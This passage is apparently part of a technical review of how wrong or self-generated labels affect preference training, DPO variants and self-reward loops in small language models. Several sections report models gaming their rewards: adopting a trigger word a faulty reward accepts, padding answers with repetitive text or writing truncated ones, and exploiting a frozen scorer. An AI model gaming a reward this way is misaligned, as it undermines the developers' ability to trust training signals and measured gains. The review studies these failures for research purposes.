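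In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one of the studies, when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped.

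Errors that a model can learn to trigger did far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a reward that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained on correct rewards. When the trigger was beginning the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage.

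These studies used reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers throughout training. A single round of DPO on fixed pairs gives a model less opportunity to find such a trigger. A self-reward loop restores that opportunity because the model writes new answers each round. If the judge favours long answers, each round begins with longer answers than the last.

Some systematic errors are harmless because they rarely change which answer ranks higher. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B preference model trained on graded ratings had 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference models. When the ratings were consistently shifted, accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6%. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered it to 80.4%. About half of random labels are right, so this corresponds to an error rate of roughly 12%.

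### Preference models trained on flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as preference models on 160,800 human-labelled pairs, with up to half of the labels swapped at random. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points, and it stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score difference between the two responses in a pair shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

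The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this contrast, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. It also implies that a perfectly fitted model would lose half its score difference by the time 25% of labels are wrong. Gemma's 33% is therefore too high to come from the formula alone. One pass through the data may not have brought Gemma's scores close to their best fit.

Wu then had each DeBERTa or Gemma model choose the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. But the scores from the models trained on swapped labels kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Random errors also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16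 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, probably because length is easy to detect and the swapped labels gave weaker evidence about content.

The effect depended heavily on which pairs were swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% with the clearest preferences, the resulting DeBERTa model disagreed with the model trained on unswapped labels on 23% of test pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% with the narrowest preferences, disagreement rose to 40%, close to the 44% for a model trained on pure noise. This seems bad for self-judging, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every pair in that narrowest 30%, whereas a judge that guesses on close pairs gets half of them right.

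Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated the milder case in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on pairs of its own answers, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter preference model whose labels were treated as correct. One kind of noise flipped labels at random, and another made errors more likely when the two answers had similar scores. Both did about the same harm at the same overall error rate.

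### DPO on flipped labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This pattern fits the factor $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. The factor falls from 1 to 0.8 over the first ten points of error and from 0.2 to zero over the last ten. The trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but lost more often than it won when half were wrong. A stronger drift penalty generally didn't help.

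Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer small models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. To test preference models, they had each one pick the best of 20 answers. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose the result over an ordinary answer from the model before preference training. HH is a set of dialogues, and TL;DR is a set of summaries.

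| Model | Data | Preference model: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | DPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO lost 15 to 19 points in all four cases, and the preference models lost 10 to 20. With 20% flipped, the preference models lost less than DPO in three of the four cases, perhaps because choosing the top answer depends only on the order of the scores.

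The true error rates are higher than those in the column headings, because the original human labels also contain mistakes. If 25% of them were wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 45%. Gao and colleagues put the usual range of original error rates at 20–40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses software that flags suspicious labels, and reports estimates of up to nearly 50% for some public datasets. A flagged label isn't always wrong, but many of the 25% of HH labels that a preference model disagreed with in *RLTHF* (2025) probably were, because reversing all of them raised DPO's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%.

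### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several variants of DPO are designed to limit the damage from label errors. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the ordinary loss with a label-reversed copy, as CREAM does, but with $1-e$ in place of the consistency rate $C$. This doesn't recover the true preference. If flips have reduced a 90% preference to 58%, cDPO with $e = 0.4$ reduces it again, to about 52%. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the cDPO loss from the flip model and notes that the loss is biased.

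Robust DPO (rDPO), the method introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels, but it varies more between pairs. With $e = 0.4$, each pair contributes three times its ordinary loss minus twice the reversed loss, so single pairs have large effects in both directions and the errors cancel only over a large dataset. At $e = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, and the labels carry no information about which response is better.

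Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a third approach, UDPO, which builds the possibility of a flip into the predicted probability. If $\Delta$ is the model's current score difference in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one, and mislabeled pairs are often among them. UDPO gives these pairs almost no weight and learns most from pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally. This helps if a large gap in the wrong direction is a sign of a bad label, but it could do harm if the label is right and the model's scores are far off.

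Averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate was 71.4% with plain DPO, 70.7% with cDPO, 84.7% with rDPO and 85.9% with UDPO. Qwen-3-1.7B's was 65.9% with plain DPO, 63.6% with cDPO, 74.5% with rDPO and 79.4% with UDPO. Not all of the improvement over plain DPO comes from correcting labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that stops widening the gap between two answers beyond a set size, makes no allowance for wrong labels but still reached 81.8% for Llama and 72.0% for Qwen. Plain DPO may have done so much worse because it kept training on every label until the gaps became extreme.

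Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher knows the true preferences. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures each method's estimation error as a fraction of the true values. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO's error was 0.23 lower than plain DPO's, and cDPO's was 0.04 higher. When the flips depended on features of the answers, rDPO's advantage over plain DPO fell to 0.11. rDPO's correction assumes the same error rate for every pair, which was no longer true.

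Experiments with language models gave similar results. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on properties such as length, and found cDPO and rDPO only moderately resilient, though better than plain DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested random flips on safety data and found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but that performance still fell noticeably at higher flip rates.

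These corrections are hard to use in a self-reward loop because the error rate is unknown, differs between easy and hard prompts, and changes whenever the judge does. It also can't be estimated from the labels alone. If a judge's labels favour A over B 80% of the time, A may be clearly better and 20% of the labels wrong, or the labels may be accurate and the true preference 80–20. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats mislabelled pairs and uncertain ones as separate kinds of noise for this reason, but telling them apart requires some trusted labels.

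Wang, Liu and colleagues show that UDPO still finds the right answer if a developer overestimates the error rate, but their proof assumes that the better answer would always win if the labels had no errors. If people really split 80–20 and the developer assumes a 20% error rate, UDPO still ranks the two answers correctly but trains the model as if everyone preferred the same one. Corrections of this kind don't help on prompts where the judge is wrong more than half the time, because they treat the majority label as correct.

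### Self-reward fidelity

The experiments so far kept the source of the labels fixed. In a self-reward loop, training on wrong labels also changes the judge that produces the next ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, using the procedure of Yuan and colleagues. Their main task was safety. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, judged each one safe or unsafe, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. They measured answer quality as the share of answers that GPT-5, the oracle, classified as safe.

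They measured the judge by its self-reward fidelity. If $o(x,y)$ is the oracle's score for an answer and $r(x,y)$ the model's own score, both between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

with the average taken over answers that the current model writes. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is simply the share that match the oracle's.

Without any added errors, the loop lowered Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. The other three models improved, Qwen-3-4B among them, with Qwen-2.5-7B rising from 86.6% to 90.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 89.9% to 92.2%. Size doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B got worse and Qwen-3-4B got better, since they differ by only about a billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen-3-4B started with a fidelity of 89.4%, while the larger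 Llama-3.1-8B started at 70.2%.

Zhu and colleagues changed fidelity directly to test whether it caused the difference. They either reversed a set share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct first-round verdicts on safety or corrected a share of the wrong ones. With its own verdicts, at a fidelity of 84.8%, the model gained 2.3 points in three rounds. Correcting verdicts raised answer quality to as much as 95.6%. Reducing fidelity to 80.6% cut the gain to 0.3 points. At 76.3% the model lost 6.1 points, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3.

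Llama-3.2-3B followed a similar pattern at similar levels. It improved once Zhu and colleagues had corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, which brings fidelity to about 80%. At fidelities between 74.6% and 77.4%, answer quality stopped improving and sometimes fell. The model's collapse is therefore consistent with poor starting labels, although they stress that the turning point depends on the model and the task.

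A fidelity of 72% does not show that a model judges well, because fidelity is raw accuracy and has the weakness described earlier. Since 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were safe, a judge that called every answer safe would have a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the model's 84.8%. A score of 84.8% could come from a judge that accepts 83% of safe answers and no unsafe ones, or from one that accepts 94% of both and is therefore useless for choosing between answers.

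A judge between these extremes would explain why a small amount of corruption had such a large effect. Suppose it accepts 92% of safe answers and 76% of unsafe ones, and its fidelity is about 85%. If 15% of its correct verdicts are reversed, it accepts 78% of safe answers and 80% of unsafe ones. Its labels then slightly favour unsafe answers, although 72% of its verdicts are still correct. These acceptance rates are hypothetical, but they show that the turning point may again be where $r$ falls below $f$.

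The same weakness makes fidelity hard to compare across tasks. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Qwen-3-4B had a fidelity of only 78.5%, yet the loop still raised its answer quality from 32.2% to 34.6%. With so few right answers, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 67.8%, so the model had to tell some right answers from wrong ones to reach 78.5%.

Measuring fidelity takes few labels. Zhu and colleagues found that estimates from 256 oracle labels had a standard deviation of about one point, and estimates from 32 labels had one of three to four points. Estimating the acceptance rates takes more labels. If 90% of the answers are safe, a sample of 256 contains only about 26 unsafe ones, so a developer would need to collect extra unsafe answers to estimate how often the judge accepts them.

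### The frozen-judge comparison

Wrong labels would harm a model even if the judge never changed. To separate this direct harm from the effect of a changing judge, Zhu and colleagues ran a second version of the corruption experiment. They corrupted labels only in the first round, which both versions shared. From the second round on, the current model judged its own answers in one version, and a frozen copy of the original model judged them in the other.

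The table gives changes in Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality in percentage points. The first-round changes follow from subtracting the later changes from the three-round totals.

| Starting fidelity | Round 1, shared | Rounds 2 and 3, co-trained judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
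| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At a starting fidelity of 72.1%, the corrupted labels did almost no direct harm. Answer quality fell by half a point in the first round, then held steady with a frozen judge. With a co-trained judge, it fell by another 12.8 points, even though the model was now training on its own uncorrupted verdicts. At 76.3%, the first round improved the answers and the decline came afterwards, so a developer who checked only the answers after one round would have seen nothing wrong.

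Freezing the judge also limits how much the loop can improve. With no added errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a co-trained one, whose fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. That 0.7-point gain is much smaller than the loss of more than 12 points that co-training caused in this experiment when 28% of the judge's labels were wrong.

The paper doesn't quantify the uncertainty in these figures. Several comparisons rest on single runs, and losses don't always shrink as starting fidelity rises. For example, the co-trained version lost 9.2 points after the first round at a starting fidelity of 67.8%, less than it lost at 72.1%. A gap of 12.7 points between the two judges is unlikely to be noise, but a gap of 0.7 could be. The measure of answer quality on this task covers only safety, so a model that refused every request would score well.

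### The shared-parameter account

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the same parameters write the answers and judge them. Each DPO step changes the parameters to make some answers more likely, and the change also affects the model's verdicts. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss used to train the answers, and $h$ the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the model judges. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g$ changes the judging loss by approximately

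$$-\eta\,\langle h, g\rangle$$

where $\langle h, g\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, training the answers improves the judge as well, as happened when the starting fidelity was high. If wrong labels turn $g$ far enough that the product becomes negative, the same step makes the judge worse. The worse judge supplies worse labels for the next round, and the decline can feed on itself.

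Some evidence supports this account. When Zhu and colleagues chose or altered training prompts to exploit the judge's weaknesses, answer quality collapsed and the gradients pointed in opposing directions. They also tried halving the component of each update that most affects the model's verdicts. They found this component without an oracle, by measuring how 16 sample verdicts respond to changes in the parameters. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B ended the ordinary loop at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below its starting point of 88.6%.

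The mathematics covers a single step on a fixed batch of answers. It shows what follows if the product is negative, but not that low fidelity makes it negative. Zhu and colleagues leave a proof covering several rounds to future work. The mathematics also leaves out how the answers change. The judge evaluates a different mix of answers after each round, so its fidelity could fall even if its verdict on any given answer stayed the same. The frozen judge also evaluated new answers and its results held steady, which suggests that this effect was small at moderate levels of corruption.

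The account also doesn't describe how the judge fails. When Llama-3.2-3B collapsed, its answer quality and fidelity ended at 45.4% and 44.4%. A judge that calls every answer safe would agree with the oracle only on the safe ones, so the two figures would be nearly equal, as they are here. If that is what happened, the collapse resembles the constant approval that Dash and colleagues saw in Command R7B. Separate acceptance rates for safe and unsafe answers would show whether the model had become lenient or had lost the ability to tell them apart in some other way.

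## Training runs that reward agreement or confidence

Loops that reward agreement or confidence don't require a small model to write verdicts on answers. On tests with answer keys, they have produced larger gains in small models than the loops above. But when researchers trained on many problems for long enough, the gains usually reversed.

### Gains on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark, using the model's own majority answers as labels, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024 and AMC, two sets of school competition problems, and on MATH-500.

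| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
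| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B) | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

Every model in the table improved on AMC and MATH-500, including those outside the Qwen family. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the smallest changes there mean little. Gains were also small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points.

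These results show how far a model can adapt to a known set of questions, which is easier than improving on new ones. However, Zuo and colleagues found that after Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark, its accuracy also rose on the others.

The best-known result is the rise of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Before training, the model's majority vote was already right on 37% of these questions, so it could have reached that score by learning to give its majority answer every time. The other three points amount to one question. On AMC, however, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points above its original majority vote. Training must have changed many of the majority answers, perhaps because practice on one question helped with others or because more attempts began to end in a readable answer.

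### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

In their survey of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi cite Zuo and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 204. Of 100 attempts, 10 end in 180, 3 end in 204, and the other 87 are scattered over many other wrong answers. The label is 180, so the software wrongly rewards 10 attempts and gives nothing to the 3 right ones. The remaining 87 attempts get zero, as they would with the right label, so 87% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

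If a share $\ell$ of the labels is right, the overall share of right rewards is

$$\ell + (1-\ell)(1 - m - c)$$

where $m$ and $c$ are the average shares of attempts that give the majority answer and the right answer on the wrongly labelled questions. With $\ell = 0.37$, a reward accuracy of 92% requires $m + c$ to be about 13%, as in the example. This fits another of Zuo and colleagues' measurements, that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the starting model's attempts.

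The 92% is only about five points better than giving every attempt a reward of zero, which would have been correct about 87% of the time because only about 13% of the model's attempts were right. On a wrongly labelled question, only wrong attempts earn a reward. In the example, the acceptance rates are $r = 0$ for right answers and $f = 10/97$ for wrong ones, so the update makes 180 more likely and 204 less likely.

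Zuo and colleagues call the correct zeros "lucky hits" and say they make the training signal reliable. But those zeros don't help the model find 204, because its three correct attempts also get zero. A simpler explanation for the gain is that all the rewards are correct on the 37% of questions with correct labels, and the model has little accuracy to lose on the others.

Lucky hits also become rarer as the answers converge. If all 100 attempts gave the answer 180, every reward would be wrong. In the AIME run, reward accuracy fell from its initial 92% but stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

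### Five rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. They trained the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested it on separate competition problems. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability.

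| Reward | Score of an answer | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of $p_t$ from the uniform distribution | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

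The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers score lower. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The model learned to write answers too short to include the reasoning.

Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.2. Repeated text is easy to predict, so if the model adds 150 tokens of it at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.06. Both entropy rewards led to repetitive text.

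Majority voting avoids these problems because it scores only the final answer. Early in training, it matched or beat training with true labels on all three tests. Then accuracy fell while agreement between the attempts kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps.

He et al. tried to prevent the decline by tuning the temperature, the number of attempts, the drift penalty and how often they updated the model between votes. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. A drift penalty delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 steps.

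Training collapsed sooner when the model took a majority vote over more attempts per problem. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that a larger sample strengthens the majority signal, so the model converges faster on answers that may be wrong. A developer who adds votes to make the labels more reliable could therefore shorten the useful part of training.

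Freezing the scorer doesn't solve the problem for self-certainty either. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model learned to exploit a frozen scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the model still worked at step 150. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse with written verdicts, where the frozen judge was safer. But Zhao and colleagues' run was short, and self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

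Time to collapse also varied between models, and size did not explain the differences. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on examples of long reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

He and colleagues propose choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long they take to collapse. Among seven models, those that took longer also gained more from training with true labels. They define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, so the measure requires an answer key, although they describe it as needing no labels.

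### The number of training problems

He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more became less accurate as agreement rose. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did.

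With a fixed number of updates, the model sees each of 32 problems 600 times, but each of 512 problems only about 38 times. On the small set, all eight attempts at a problem soon agree, and the model then learns nothing further from it under GRPO. He and colleagues attribute the stability to this local overfitting. The model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting version as the one trained on 32.

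A run on 40 AMC questions was also stable. Small question sets may explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such large gains without a collapse. Two of their sets were small, although MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues' runs failed.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes the effect of dataset size to the parameters that problems share. A parameter that affects every answer, such as one that makes a particular number more likely, changes at every update, while a parameter that affects only one problem changes only when that problem is in the batch.

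Ding's simplest model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−". The probability of "+" on problem $i$ is $\sigma(z_i)$, with $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence. If the majority of three attempts determines the reward, the average push on a problem with probability $p$ of answering "+" is

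$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This pushes each problem towards the answer it already favours. The push is strongest when the favoured answer has a probability of about 79%, then fades as the model becomes certain. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the problems together follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. If half the problems favour each answer equally strongly, the average is zero and each problem settles on its own favourite. Random sampling soon upsets this balance. Suppose it shifts every problem slightly towards "+". As long as the favoured answers are below 79%, the shift strengthens the push on problems that favour "+" and weakens the opposite push on the rest, so the imbalance grows. Above 79%, the imbalance shrinks.

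More problems make collapse more likely because each one settles more slowly, in proportion to $1/N$, while the shared imbalance grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. The imbalance therefore has longer to grow before the model makes up its mind. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F_{\max}/F(a)\big)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the starting value of $|z_i|$, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.096. In simulations, collapse began where the numerator would be about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number is about 500 if each favoured answer starts at 62%, and about 4,500 if it starts at 73%. If it starts above 79%, this model never collapses. Beyond the critical number, every problem ends with the same answer, so agreement is perfect and accuracy equals the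 share of problems for which that answer is right.

Ding tested the mechanism by training a small Transformer without labels. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence that shared parameters caused collapse in that network. Collapse was also more severe with more problems and with a less confident starting model. But the formula's numerical predictions underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse, so a developer can't use the formula to choose a safe dataset size.

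### Masking the wrong labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels by training three Qwen3 models on mathematics with true labels, with majority labels, and with majority labels after removing the wrong ones. With all the majority labels, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable.

Label accuracy had declined before performance fell sharply. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe a loop in which wrong labels make wrong answers more common, and those answers then produce more wrong labels. Their test identifies a cause, but it isn't a remedy for a loop that has no answer key, because finding the wrong labels requires one.

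The result also fits Ding's account. As the model drifts towards giving the same answer to every problem, most of its labels become wrong. Removing the wrong labels stops the drift from reinforcing itself, whatever started it.

Wrong labels alone don't always cause a collapse. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels used in training was right, but training stayed stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. The harm from wrong labels seems to depend on how many problems contribute updates to the shared parameters. The result also raises the question of why the model improved when its labels gave it almost no correct information.

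### Learning to finish an answer

Training may teach a model to present answers it could already work out. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for much of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on MATH-500. They divided the benchmark into five difficulty levels and trained on each separately.

| Difficulty | Accuracy before → after | Average length before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% → 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
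| 2 | 33.0% → 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% → 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% → 58.7% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% → 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

Before training, the model was less accurate on the easiest problems than on those at level 4, so difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems were also the longest, and the test cut answers off at 3,072 tokens. Many probably ran on without giving a final answer that the software could read. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge, and they may well be right, but the large gains on easy problems seem to have come more from the model learning when to stop.

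Training on majority votes can teach a model to finish its answers in the required form even when the voted label is wrong, if finished answers earn rewards more often than unfinished ones. A suitable control would reward any answer that ends in the required form, right or wrong. If this control produced most of the gain, the vote would have contributed little. Testing the starting model with a longer token limit and a clearer prompt would also help show how much of the gain comes from finishing answers correctly formatted.

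### Random rewards

Even rewards unrelated to the answers can raise a model's score. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true labels. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

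This contradicts the simple theory of Rad and colleagues, in which training has no direction when a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Shao and colleagues point to a limit in GRPO that the theory omits. An update can raise a token's probability only so far, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in computer code, which works well for it.

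Other researchers dispute this. One group calculates that the limit's effect is too small to matter, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Another group suspects that the models had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark that the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

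The result weakens the evidence from Qwen2.5-Math in particular. Zuo and colleagues mainly compare against the untrained model, so any reward might have produced a large part of their 36.7-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Subtracting Shao and colleagues' 21.4 points wouldn't isolate the vote's contribution, because the set-ups differed. Isolating it would require a run with coin-flip rewards and otherwise identical settings.

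The Llama results are more convincing on this point. Majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, while random rewards did little for Llama models. The vote therefore probably contributed to the gain, although there is still no control for format.

### Earlier training in mathematics

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, partly wrong labels, and rewards the model generates itself. They measured progress on benchmarks separate from the training problems. Qwen models, which were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, improved in mathematics and science under all three. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

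The models also learned at different speeds. Trained on eight problems with true labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum training reward in 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests it was memorising the answers.

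The gains Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama don't contradict this, because they were measured on the questions the models had trained on. A model can become more consistent on a fixed set of problems without learning anything that carries over to other problems.

Comparing model families can't isolate the effect of pretraining, since Qwen and Llama differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore worked with a single model, giving the base version of Llama-3.2-3B more pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. The model now improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning was necessary, and fine-tuning on final solutions alone failed. The extra pretraining strengthened the effect. This is the best evidence that what a small model has already learned determines whether it can gain from its own signals. It also means that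 the model got the missing ability from training outside the loop.

### Sharpening existing answers

All these explanations are compatible with sharpening, in which training makes a model's most likely answers more common. He et al. tracked this process on four MATH-500 problems, using 1,024 attempts at each. On one problem, the attempts were initially scattered across many answers, and the most common answer had a small lead with less than 7% of them. After 50 training steps, it had 99%.

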